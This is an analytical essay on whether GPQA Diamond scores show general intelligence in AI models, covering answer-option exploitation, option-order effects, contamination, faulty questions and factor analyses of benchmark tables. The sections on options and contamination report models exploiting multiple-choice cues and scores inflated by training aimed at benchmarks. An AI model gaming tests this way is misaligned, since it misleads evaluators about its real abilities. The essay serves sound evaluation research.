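### The same standard for a misread clock

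Critics who point to simple mistakes need the same kind of argument. Suppose a clock shows three o'clock and a model gives the time as a quarter past twelve. The model may well have mixed up the two hands. To conclude from this that the model is not generally intelligent, a critic has to show that it fails on clocks in general and not just on this picture, that the failure reflects the lack of an ability broader than clock reading, and that general intelligence requires that ability.

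Cronbach and Meehl list three ways to interpret a failed prediction, and each applies here. The experiment may have been flawed, for example if the software shrank the picture until the clock's hands were blurred. The test may not measure the construct, general intelligence, because reading a dial may depend on a narrow visual skill. Or the theory may be wrong to connect general intelligence with reading a dial. A person blind from birth can't read a wall clock by sight, and nobody takes this as evidence about that person's intelligence. A human-easy task is one that most adults do correctly without special training. It is easy for them because of their eyes and upbringing, so failing it can mean something different for a system that has neither.

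How much a well-confirmed failure counts also depends on the claim being tested. It refutes the claim that a model can do everything a well-educated adult can, whatever the model's GPQA score. But if general intelligence means Spearman's general factor, or efficiency at learning in Chollet's sense, the failure settles almost nothing by itself.

The IQ score remains credible despite the three teachers' complaints because IQ tests have decades of successful predictions about children behind them. GPQA has no such record as a measure of general intelligence in models, so its defenders can't yet treat the clock errors as an isolated puzzle that doesn't affect the test's standing. Clock reading has no such record either. Critics could start to build one by varying the dials and the wording, by describing the position of the hands in words to see whether the model can then work out the time, and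 by checking whether the models that misread clocks also misread maps, gauges and diagrams. If the errors are confined to dials, the failure is a gap in one skill, but if they extend to tasks without pictures, the critics' case becomes much stronger.

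## What GPQA questions demand and what else can raise the score

A high GPQA score is good evidence of scientific reasoning only if the questions require such reasoning and a model can't easily do well without it. GPQA's makers ask people not to republish their questions, so here is an invented one, easier than most of the real ones:

> An unknown liquid has the formula C₄H₈O₂, and its infrared spectrum shows that it is an ester. Its proton NMR spectrum, which reveals how the hydrogen atoms are arranged, includes a single peak at 2.0 ppm from three hydrogens and a group of four peaks at 4.1 ppm from two. A chemist adds an excess of methylmagnesium bromide, then dilute acid. Which of these compounds forms? (A) acetone (B) 2-methylbutan-2-ol (C) 2-methylpropan-2-ol (D) acetic acid

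The solver needs to recall two facts and derive the rest. Hydrogens near 4.1 ppm sit on a carbon next to an oxygen atom, and the reagent adds a methyl group to an ester's central carbon, then a second if there is enough reagent. The two hydrogens at 4.1 ppm produce four peaks, which means they have three neighbouring hydrogens, so the oxygen carries an ethyl group and the liquid is ethyl acetate. Its central carbon already has one methyl group and gains two more, so the answer is C. A solver who mistook the liquid for methyl propanoate, an ester with the same formula, would choose B.

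Elimination requires less knowledge. Someone who remembers only that this reagent turns esters into alcohols can cross out A and D, which aren't alcohols, and guess between the other two. A model that did this on every question would score about 50%, which is what GPT-4o scored on Diamond.

### Rating what a question requires

Specialist questions don't always involve a derivation. *KLEAR* (2026) rated 7,340 questions from three Korean benchmarks on the level of knowledge they require and how hard it is to apply that knowledge to the case. Most questions (61.7%) needed professional knowledge, but in 61.1% the recalled fact or rule was itself the answer. In 39.6% of the questions, a solver only had to recall a specialist's fact. Rating GPQA the same way would be very useful, since its makers set out to avoid such questions.

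*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more ambitious system called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), in which GPT-4o rates each question on 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and working out what other people believe. Five cover fields of knowledge, and the last two cover how unusual the question is and how long it would take a competent person. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or more", with a written description and three examples for every level. As a check, five people rated a sample and settled on common ratings, which had an average correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4o's.

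To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues select the questions whose demand on that scale is at least as high as on any other. They plot the model's success rate at each level of demand and fit a falling S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge, so it should answer about half the questions at that level correctly. It answered 62% of the selected questions correctly. If a tester added hundreds of copies of the hardest ones, that average would drop below 40%, but the model's ability would stay at 4.3.

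The 16,108 questions come from 20 benchmarks, and GPQA is not one of them. The ADeLe Team compared what benchmarks claim to measure with what their questions demand, and gave each a validity percentage. Among tests similar to GPQA, SciBench, a set of university science problems, got 40% and a chemistry benchmark got 25%. Nine of the 14 benchmarks compared got zero. The percentages match the number of abilities a benchmark both claims and measures, divided by the number it either claims or measures. This is a harsh standard, because a physics problem loses marks for also requiring some algebra, which is a normal part of physics. The low percentages show that the tests mix several abilities, as GPQA surely does, but not that their scores are useless.

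The ratings also show that most of the 20 benchmarks require almost no spatial reasoning or understanding of other minds, so a model could do well on nearly all of them and still be poor at both. The whole collection is text, so it provides no evidence about whether models can read clock faces.

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether the ratings could predict results. For each of 15 models, they trained a simple statistical forecaster to estimate whether the model would answer a question correctly, based on the question's ratings and how easy it is to guess. They scored the forecasts by AUROC, the probability that a question the model got right received a higher forecast than one it got wrong. A coin toss scores 0.5, as does a benchmark average, because it assigns the same probability to every question.

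| Questions to predict | Forecaster using demand ratings | Language model trained on the question text |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Tasks absent from the training data | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Benchmarks absent from the training data | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The ratings help most on unfamiliar material, but they are less accurate there. For o1, the strongest model in the study, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for a general audience, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. That number appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, which is not a percentage of correct predictions. Its AUROC on new tasks was 0.85. Even so, such a profile is much better evidence of how a model will do on an untested task than a single score.

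### What the options give away

A model may be able to use the information in the four answer options without understanding the question. To measure how much this helps, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the right answer from the options alone in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. Where a benchmark had no separate training questions, they trained the model on half of the test and scored it on the other half. The model got 39% on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark covering 57 subjects, compared with 25% for guessing. It got 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, and 34% on SuperGPQA, a larger set inspired by GPQA and written with help from language models, compared with 10% for guessing on each.

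GPQA's makers took steps to prevent such shortcuts, so the SuperGPQA result doesn't apply to GPQA. The experiment also measures how much a model can infer from the answer options when trained to exploit them, and a model that sees the whole question may not use those clues. Without that training, the same small model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro.

Removing the answer options is a more direct test. Chandak and colleagues asked models to write their own answers to Diamond questions, then used another language model to compare these with the answer key. Its grades agreed closely with those of human graders. Many questions make no sense without their options, so the researchers kept only the 126 that two human reviewers judged to be specific enough and to have a single correct answer. Accuracy fell by more than 20% across models, and the best model scored 60%.

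Lucky guesses explain part of such a fall. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, give a formula that separates them from the rest. If *F* is a model's accuracy without options and there are *k* options, a model that guesses blindly whenever it doesn't know the answer should score

*F* + (1 − *F*)/*k*

Raman and colleagues call any accuracy above this exploitation. For a model that scores 60% without options, the formula gives 70% with four options. If the model actually scored 80% with options, guessing would account for 10 of the 20 additional points, and the other 10 would have to come from something else in the options. For instance, the model might check its work for a mistake when its result isn't among the options.

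Raman and colleagues tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, including Diamond, and pooled the results. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before they started reasoning. When a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them, picking the option closest to its own answer explained only about 23% of cases. Most models did worse in another condition, where "no other option is correct" sometimes replaced the right answer.

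The gap on GPQA is probably smaller than 30 to 40 points. A program marked the written answers by strict rules, so some correct answers may have been marked wrong because of their form. The figure also pools results from several much easier benchmarks. The study does support a practical remedy, which is to have the model finish its reasoning before it sees the options. When models did this, their multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to their performance without options.

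### Option order and habits of test-taking

Even the position of the correct answer can affect the score. *Evaluation is All You Need* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested four small reasoning models on Diamond, running each question 64 times per condition. The baseline condition always put the correct answer at A, as some testing programs do. Moving the correct answer or changing the order of the option letters mostly shifted scores by more than five points, while repeating an identical run changed them by less than one. The models generally did best with the correct answer at A. Larger models may be less sensitive, and testers can avoid most of the problem by shuffling the options.

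Training aimed at the multiple-choice format is harder to detect because outsiders rarely see the training data, but there are some indirect signs of it. When Raman and colleagues withheld the question and included "no other option is correct" among the options, reasoning models chose that option 56% of the time, although it was right only 25% of the time. In their written reasoning, the models often treated the exercise as a trick question. Chandak and colleagues found that model rankings changed when they removed the options. On Diamond, Meta's Llama-4 Scout and Microsoft's WizardLM dropped sharply, while some small chat models moved up. Some models may have learned the format better than the subject, but the ranking changes don't show what caused the difference.

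### Contamination

A model may also have been trained on the test questions, which could raise its score. GPQA has been public since 2023, though *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) rightly notes that a question's presence online does not prove that a particular model trained on it.

The clearest figures concern MMLU. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six models on 513 MMLU questions by hiding part of each, such as one of the options, and asking the models to fill the gap. On average, it flagged 72.5% of the questions as memorised, compared with about 5% for random answers. This probably overstates the problem, because a knowledgeable model can often roughly guess a missing option. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, had the highest rate of partial matches for hidden options (76.6%) but never reproduced a hidden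 word exactly. In a separate experiment, most models became less accurate as the wording moved further from the original. This is more worrying because the reworded questions require the same knowledge, though some may also have been harder to understand.

None of this gives a contamination rate for GPQA, but we can work out how much memorisation it would take to explain the top scores. Suppose a model could really solve 81% of Diamond questions, like the experts, and had also memorised the answers to a random share *c* of them. Its score would be

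*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.81

To reach 96%, *c* would have to be about 0.79, meaning the model had memorised almost four in five questions. A few leaked questions can therefore add a point or two, but they can't raise an expert-level model's score to 96%. Memorising most of the set could, and this is possible because the complete file contains all 198 answers and a model could be trained on it.

### Faulty questions and the ceiling on scores

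*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) divides faulty questions into those with ambiguous wording, those with wrong answer keys, and those where the grading software rejects correct answers. GPQA's format mostly limits the third problem to replies the software can't read, but the first two remain. According to LabIndex, Epoch AI estimated that at least 90% of Diamond is valid and that about 8% of the questions may be invalid.

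If about 16 of the 198 questions (8%) are faulty, 182 are sound. A model that got all the sound ones right and guessed blindly on the rest would score about 94%. Artificial Analysis measured 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra, or about 191 correct answers. To reach that score, the model would have to match the answer key on at least nine of the faulty questions, even if it got every sound one right. The probability of doing that by blind guessing is less than 1%.

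A score above about 92% has several possible explanations. Fewer than 16 questions may be faulty. A model can also match the answer key on a flawed question, either by working out what the writer meant despite ambiguous wording or by making the same mistake as the writer. Or the model may have memorised the key, in which case its answers to the faulty questions would be among the best places to look for contamination. Nobody can tell from the score alone which explanation is correct. Scores above about 92% therefore depend partly on how models handle questions that may have no right answer, which is a poor basis for ranking them.

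*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) offers a rough way to find questions whose official answers need checking. It flags a question if stronger models tend to agree on an answer other than the official one, and it flagged six of the 165 Diamond questions it covered. Either the official answer is wrong or the models fell for a plausible wrong option, which GPQA's writers had included on purpose. The paper assumes the second explanation, but only specialists working through the six questions could tell which is correct.

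### Recall or reasoning?

An essay on the site From the New World argues that GPQA isn't a reasoning benchmark. According to the essay, the questions must test narrow expertise because they defeat clever people from other fields, and high scores show that models retrieve information better than a search engine does. The questions do defeat such people, but this shows only that specialised knowledge is necessary, not that it is sufficient. The outsiders in GPQA's trials could look up individual facts on the web and still got most questions wrong. In a comment published with the essay, a chemist says that most organic chemists with a PhD would have to write out all the forms of a molecule to answer one of the questions, which also suggests that recall isn't enough.

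The main evidence for reasoning is the jump in Diamond scores between GPT-4o and o1. Reasoning models write a great deal. *The Metanym Game* (2026) cut off replies at 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words), and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave no readable answer to 103 of the 198 questions. When the limit was raised to four times that length, the number fell to 13. These results show how much working the model produces, but it may not need all of it.

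But o1 may also have known more than GPT-4o, and reasoning over the options makes them easier to exploit. Small models help separate these explanations, because Zhou and colleagues found that a model's knowledge depends mostly on its size, whereas training it to reason at length improves its logical and quantitative abilities. If GPQA tested only recall, small reasoning models should do badly on it. Yet one with 32 billion parameters scored 67% in Zhu and colleagues' baseline condition, while Mistral Large 2407, which has 123 billion parameters but no training in long reasoning, scored 51% in a test by Epoch AI. The 67% is probably a few points too high because the right answer was always at A, but that can't explain the whole gap. Size still mattered, since the smallest of the four reasoning models, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored only 40%.

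This evidence makes the pure retrieval view hard to defend. It isn't conclusive, because the small models learned from a larger model's worked solutions, which could have taught them some science as well as a way of reasoning. It also doesn't show how far the reasoning extends. Microsoft reports that the same model can score above 90% on an undemanding "reasoning" test and below 15% on a demanding one, so saying that a model can reason means little unless we also say how demanding the problems are.

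Alibaba's Qwen3 would suit a cleaner experiment, because testers can switch its long reasoning off. They could remove the answer options from Diamond questions and test the model with and without a sheet of the relevant facts, each time with reasoning on and off. If the fact sheet helped a lot and reasoning added little, the retrieval view would be mostly right. If the model failed even with the fact sheet until reasoning was switched on, the questions would measure what their makers intended.

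## How scores on different benchmarks correlate across models

To look for Spearman's general factor in AI models, researchers start with a table of scores that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They have analysed several such tables since 2023, and most of the analyses found one dominant dimension. GPQA is among the best indicators of that dimension, but it is much less clear what the dimension represents.

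### From a score table to a principal component

A score of 60% may be excellent on one benchmark and poor on another, so an analyst first standardises each benchmark's scores by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary. Each benchmark's scores then have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The analyst then calculates the correlation between each pair of benchmarks and puts the results in a square grid called the correlation matrix. The grid has 1s along its diagonal because each benchmark correlates perfectly with itself.

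Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most across the models. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights alone could increase the variance. This sum is the first principal component, and its variance is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. Each of *k* standardised benchmarks has a variance of 1, so dividing the eigenvalue by *k* gives the component's share of the total variance.

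Suppose three benchmarks, in science, programming and mathematics, all correlate with one another at 0.8. None of them stands out, so the best weights are equal, at about 0.58 each. The eigenvalue is then the sum of any row of the matrix:

1 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.6

The first component accounts for 2.6/3, or 87%, of the variance. The other two components have eigenvalues of 0.2 each and share the remaining 13%. If the benchmarks were unrelated, each component would account for a third. A benchmark's loading on the first component is its weight times the square root of the eigenvalue, here 0.58 × √2.6 ≈ 0.93. Weights and loadings look alike in published tables, but adding benchmarks shrinks the weights and doesn't necessarily shrink the loadings.

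Factor analysis is a similar method that starts from Spearman's equation. It allows for a part of each score that is specific to the benchmark, such as luck or the effect of an odd answer format, whereas principal component analysis uses its components to explain all the variation. In the example, a single factor with a loading of √0.8 ≈ 0.89 on each benchmark reproduces all three correlations. This factor accounts for 80% of the variance, and the other 20% is specific to the individual benchmarks.

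These percentages can overstate the strength of the common dimension when there are few benchmarks. If every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of 0.5, the first component accounts for 60% of the variance with five benchmarks but only 52.5% with 20. Large components can also appear by chance when there are few models. To guard against this, analysts use a method called parallel analysis. They repeat the calculation on random or shuffled scores and keep only the components that are larger than chance would produce.

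### Results from early models

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 language models of the GPT-3 generation on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They settled on three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and the prediction of ordinary text. Together the factors explained 82% of the variance. Their correlations with one another ranged from 0.22 to 0.51, so they weren't fully separate. The three-factor model fitted the data poorly, which is unsurprising with barely more language models than tasks, but a second statistical method better suited to small samples gave similar results.

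One of their results seems to conflict with the idea of a single ability. Models that developers had trained further to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at predicting text (−0.50). If one ability governed both, they should rise or fall together. But this training is meant to change the habit of predicting raw web text, so the loss may be weak evidence about the abilities users care about.

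A much larger study, Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), found a general factor. It covered 591 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, after near-duplicates and withdrawn models were removed from an initial 3,862. The average correlation between the 12 tests was 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for people on typical ability tests. The general factor explained 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in people. Ilić and Gignac had expected to find four separate, narrower abilities as well, but the data supported only one, a mixture of knowledge and reading.

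The factor is so strong partly because the tests were similar. Nine of the 12 came from MMLU, the exam-style benchmark, and the three measures of specialist knowledge correlated with one another at 0.98 or more. None of the 12 tested vision or spatial reasoning. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge this and call the factor "artificial general ability" rather than intelligence. Psychologists distinguish intelligence from achievement, or what someone has learned, and Ilić and Gignac leave open which of the two the scores reflect. A model trained on more material in every subject would lead on all 12 tests without being any better at new problems.

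### GPQA as an indicator of the common factor

Neither study included GPQA, but later ones did. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyzed Artificial Analysis scores for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported only one factor, which explained 75% of the variance. GPQA Diamond had the highest loading, meaning that the factor explained a larger share of the variance in its scores than in those of any other benchmark.

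| Benchmark | What it tests | Loading | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 0.943 | 89% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 0.926 | 86% |
| SciCode | Code for scientific research | 0.922 | 85% |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 0.875 | 77% |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 0.870 | 76% |
| IFBench | Following precise instructions | 0.861 | 74% |
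| Terminal Bench | Tasks at a computer's command line | 0.834 | 70% |
| MMLU Pro | Exam questions in many subjects | 0.825 | 68% |
| τ-Bench | Conversations that require using tools | 0.818 | 67% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard expert questions | 0.768 | 59% |

If general intelligence meant only this factor, GPQA would be close to the best single measure available. Its lead may be partly due to timing, because a benchmark correlates well with others only if its scores vary widely across models. Over these years, GPQA scores ranged from near guessing to above 90%, while most models scored close to zero on Humanity's Last Exam. The best models now all score near the top of GPQA, so an analysis of those models alone would probably give it a lower loading.

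Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers a wider range of tasks, including video, games and the operation of a computer. There the first principal component captures only about half the variance, which suggests that the 75% depends partly on how similar the ten benchmarks are. GPQA Diamond again comes first, with a weight of 0.30. SimpleBench, a set of everyday trick questions that people find easy, has a weight of 0.27, the same as several technical benchmarks. (These are weights, so they aren't comparable with the loadings in the table. If 16 benchmarks contributed equally, each would have a weight of 0.25.)

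Models that score higher on GPQA's graduate science questions also tend to score higher on SimpleBench's simple written questions. This counts against the view that GPQA and simple tasks measure unrelated things, but it doesn't show that the models do well on the simple questions. Few models have been tested on every benchmark, so Epoch AI estimated each missing score from the five most similar models, which may make the table of scores look more orderly than it is.

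A second component was only borderline statistically significant. It gives positive weights to agent tasks, in which a model carries out a series of actions on a computer, and negative weights to video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, which explains the "Claudiness" in the title. The five lowest were all from OpenAI. Random noise would be unlikely to sort the models by developer like this, so the component probably reflects something real.

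### How far a correlation helps with prediction

The correlations between individual pairs of benchmarks are also high. Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. These are rank correlations, which measure how similar the order of the models is on two benchmarks and ignore the size of the gaps between scores. Some of the correlations are based on as few as five models.

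A correlation of 0.68 is impressive as a fact about the field, but it is less useful for predicting how a particular model will do. Treat it as an ordinary correlation, and suppose a model is one standard deviation above average on a reasoning test. The best guess is that it is 0.68 standard deviations above average on a coding test. The typical error of that guess is

√(1 − 0.68²) ≈ 0.73

standard deviations. Knowing the first score has reduced the uncertainty by only about a quarter.

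A combination of many scores is steadier than any one of them. Epoch AI combines results from dozens of benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which places models on a single scale. The method gives each model a capability *C* and fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, with a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The curves let researchers compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmarks, as long as other models were tested on both sets. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set them by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It rates only models with at least four benchmark scores.

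The ECI has a median correlation of 0.90 with the benchmarks in Epoch AI's comparison, but some of that agreement is guaranteed because those benchmarks are among its inputs. The formula also assumes a single capability, so its close fit to the scores shows that one number summarises them well, but not why they rise together. Epoch AI also calculates separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, since a model can be better at one of these than its general score suggests. It warns that developers can raise a model's ECI above its real capability by training with particular benchmarks in mind.

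### Basic cognitive tests and the common factor

Haznitrama and colleagues also asked whether the common factor extends to tests that neuropsychologists use to isolate basic abilities. They gave ten models adapted versions of three such tests:

- Raven's matrices, in which the solver works out the missing pattern in a grid.
- A search for tokens hidden in boxes, in which the solver has to avoid reopening boxes that cannot contain one.
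- The Wisconsin card sorting test, in which the solver has to discover a rule for matching cards and notice when it changes without warning.

Each test had a text version and a picture version. A model's average over all three tests correlated at 0.86 with its average on 11 standard benchmarks. With ten models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.97, so the relationship is probably real but might be only moderate. The correlation is still good evidence for a common factor, because searching for tokens in boxes has little to do with graduate science or programming.

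The picture version of Raven's matrices was an exception, with a correlation of only 0.09. Qwen3-VL-235B, an open model from Alibaba, solved about 49% of these puzzles, while GPT-5, which did better on most standard benchmarks, solved about 28%. Guessing would give 12.5%, and people average 81%. The interval around 0.09 is wide, from about −0.57 to 0.68, so a moderate relationship could easily have gone unnoticed. But if more models show the same pattern, a high GPQA score will be poor evidence of skill at this kind of visual puzzle, even though it is good evidence of skill at many text tasks. Haznitrama and colleagues found that models did worse with pictures than with text on all three tests.

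### Is the factor getting weaker?

Developers increasingly give their models different kinds of training, so the factor could weaken over time. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* argues that this has already happened. Its main analysis covers 19 models with scores on GPQA Diamond, MMLU, GSM8K (grade-school math), MATH (competition math) and HumanEval (programming). The first component explains 90% of the variance. When the paper groups models by release date and leaves out GPQA, that share falls from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 80% for the following six months, and then to 64% for the latest models, which include the first reasoning models.

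The 64% is weak evidence because it comes from only four models. In the paper's test, shuffling the scores of seven models on the same four benchmarks still gave a first component of 64% or more one time in 20, and with four models chance would produce such a figure more often. The earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, is based on eight models and then seven. The paper could not confirm a second factor in any period. Saturation could also explain the declines. As models approached the ceiling on GSM8K and MMLU, the remaining differences between them became small and noisy, which lowers correlations even if the underlying abilities are as closely linked as before.

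The paper also concludes that progress on one kind of task comes at the expense of others, because after it removed the first component (the general factor), seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. Most of this pattern follows from the arithmetic. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so after it is removed, the remainders of each model's five scores must add up to about zero. A model that is above zero on one benchmark must be below zero on others, and the average correlation must be close to −1/4 regardless of how the models work.

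With the effect of release date removed, GPQA Diamond scores correlated at 0.86 with competition mathematics but at only 0.47 with grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K). So GPQA scores seem to predict performance on other hard technical problems better than on easy ones, at least in these 19 models. Some of the difference may again be due to the ceiling on GSM8K.

### Why a general factor need not be a general ability

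*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* distinguishes psychometric *g*, a pattern in scores, from psychological *g*, a capacity in the mind that produces the pattern. The studies of models establish that the pattern exists, but several features of how companies build and test models could produce it without such a capacity.

Newer models are better at nearly everything, so benchmark scores will correlate strongly in any table that covers several years of releases. Epoch AI cites a benchmark with results from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Almost any test would rank those two in the same order. When a benchmark covers only models from a single year, its scores tend to correlate less with those on other benchmarks, because the models are closer in ability.

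A partial correlation shows how much of a relationship survives once the trend over time is removed. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.8, and each correlates at 0.85 with release date. The second figure is realistic for GPQA Diamond, since release date explains 72% of the variance in its scores in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, and 0.85² ≈ 0.72. The partial correlation is

(0.8 − 0.85 × 0.85) / (1 − 0.85²) = 0.0775 / 0.2775 ≈ 0.28

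Most of the correlation between scores on the two benchmarks arose because newer models scored higher on both. Among models released at the same time, a higher score on one would be only weak evidence of a higher score on the other.

Removing the time trend weakens the correlations much less in the real data than in this example. When the paper removed a straight-line trend from each of its five benchmarks, the average correlation was still 0.71, and the first component still explained 77% of the variance. Removing the trend may even overcorrect. If models have become better at reasoning each year, and better reasoning raises both scores, then release date is partly a proxy for reasoning, and subtracting its effect also removes some of the differences in reasoning ability.

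The general factor might be little more than an indirect measure of model size, since larger models can learn more of what their training data contain. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the factor and the number of parameters, and all three of Burnell and colleagues' factors also increased with size.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* tests this idea on 4,395 open models and 19 sets of text puzzles from a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard, which does not overlap with GPQA. The puzzles range from detecting sarcasm to keeping track of objects as people swap them. An ordinary factor analysis produced a dominant factor, with 72% of the variance that the factors explained, and model size predicted about half of the differences between models on it. The study then built a model with two stages. Size influences several capabilities, and these capabilities,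 together with measurement error, determine the scores:

capability = *w* × log(size) + a part specific to the model

transformed score = loading × capability + error

The transformation allows for scores rising along an S-shaped curve from chance towards 100%. With it applied, the dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the explained variance. They seemed to reflect simple counting and parsing, grasping meaning, and keeping track of several steps. The study concludes that size created the illusion of a general factor.

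The study's own comparisons don't support a conclusion that strong. A version with the S-shaped curve but no information about size gave almost the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and including size added little. In a more direct check, subtracting the effect of size from each score lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48 and the first eigenvalue from 11.70 to 9.34 out of a possible 19, or from about 62% to 49% of the variance. Size accounts for some of the general factor in these models, but much of it remains.

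Nobody can run the same check on the best commercial models, because their developers don't publish their sizes. Size may also matter less for them than it once did, since small models trained to reason at length can outscore much larger ones on GPQA.

Shared training data and ancestry can make scores on different benchmarks correlate. Most developers train on overlapping collections of web text, so a model that has absorbed more of it will know more chemistry, history and programming. Many open models are also modified copies of a few originals. The 4,395 models in the last study have only 64 distinct architectures. If a thousand models descend from a good original and another thousand from a poor one, the first group will score higher on nearly every test, and the sample of 2,000 will contain little more information than a sample of two. Ilić and Gignac removed near-duplicates to try to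 deal with this, and they got similar results with larger, less selective samples.

AI developers can improve a model's scores on many benchmarks at once. Google announced Gemini 3 with a table of 19 benchmarks, and other companies publish similar tables. A company that wants to lead on every benchmark can buy physics problems, programming exercises and recorded customer conversations, and train on all of them. Its scores will then rise together, as Thomson's account would predict, even if training on physics does nothing for programming.

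A factor can only be general across the tasks in the table of scores it is calculated from. People who make benchmarks or collect results prefer tasks that are widely used, economically valuable and easy to score. These tasks often involve the same skills, such as reading a long question in English and working through it step by step. Few of the tables include reading analogue clocks or solving picture puzzles. Adding 20 more mathematics tests would make the first component stronger and weight it more towards mathematics, even if the models stayed the same.

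### The deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark tables. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. The only thing developers can improve is that ability, and improving it raises every score. In the "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, and developers have to work on each separately. The scores still rise together because customers want all of these abilities and developers work on them all.

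In the deep world, a model's rise from 80% to 95% on GPQA is a reason to expect better performance even on tasks its developer never considered. In the contingent world, the same rise suggests improvement only on tasks the developer also worked on, and each further gain on any other task takes more work.

AI's history includes examples of both. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played better than any human but could do nothing else. Early language models learned mainly to predict web text, yet overtook specialised systems on one language task after another. Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on programming and agent tasks, and its 2024 and 2025 models led on those but were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also suggests a contingent world, although they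 might spend the money even if such training carried over to other tasks. The truth could easily lie between the two worlds, with abilities that share a common core but also need separate work.

To distinguish the two worlds, Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, with questions no model has seen, and checking whether its scores correlate with the general dimension. In the deep world, the models that lead on other benchmarks should also lead on this one at the first attempt, while in the contingent world their ranking should have little relation to their GPQA ranking. The comparison should use models of about the same age, so that release date doesn't affect the result, and enough of them to distinguish a correlation of 0.7 from one near zero. The picture version of Raven's matrices is a rough attempt at such a test, but its sample of ten models was too small.

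It is hard to know which tasks are unusual for a model. A developer may have already bought thousands of examples of a task that looks strange to a person. The choice of tests can also be biased in the other direction, because a benchmark attracts more attention when famous models do badly on it than when they do as well as expected. And a benchmark can serve this purpose only briefly, since developers may start training for it once it becomes known.

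An experiment on a single model would avoid most of these problems. A developer could take several copies of the model, give each one extra training in a different subject, and test them all on everything. If extra chemistry training improved programming, everyday questions and dial reading nearly as much as direct practice would, that would be strong evidence that a shared underlying ability explains the general factor. If each copy improved only in its own subject, the general factor would mostly reflect how developers spread their effort.

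## What happens when people are placed on the same scale as models

The general factor in benchmark scores comes from comparing models with each other. If a single ability lies behind it, that ability should also put people and models in one consistent order, so that whoever does better on one test usually does better on the next. At the end of 2025, it did not. Kellogg (2025), in *Gemini 3 model card leaked*, transcribed Google's comparison of four leading models on tests including GPQA Diamond and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. The table compares these models' scores with human scores.

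| Who answered | GPQA Diamond | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.9% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 88.1% | 17.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.4% | 13.6% |
| Experts in the field | 81% | no score |
| Skilled non-experts | 22% | no score |
| Average person tested | no score | 60% |

All four models beat the experts on GPQA Diamond but did much worse on the puzzles than the average person who tried them.

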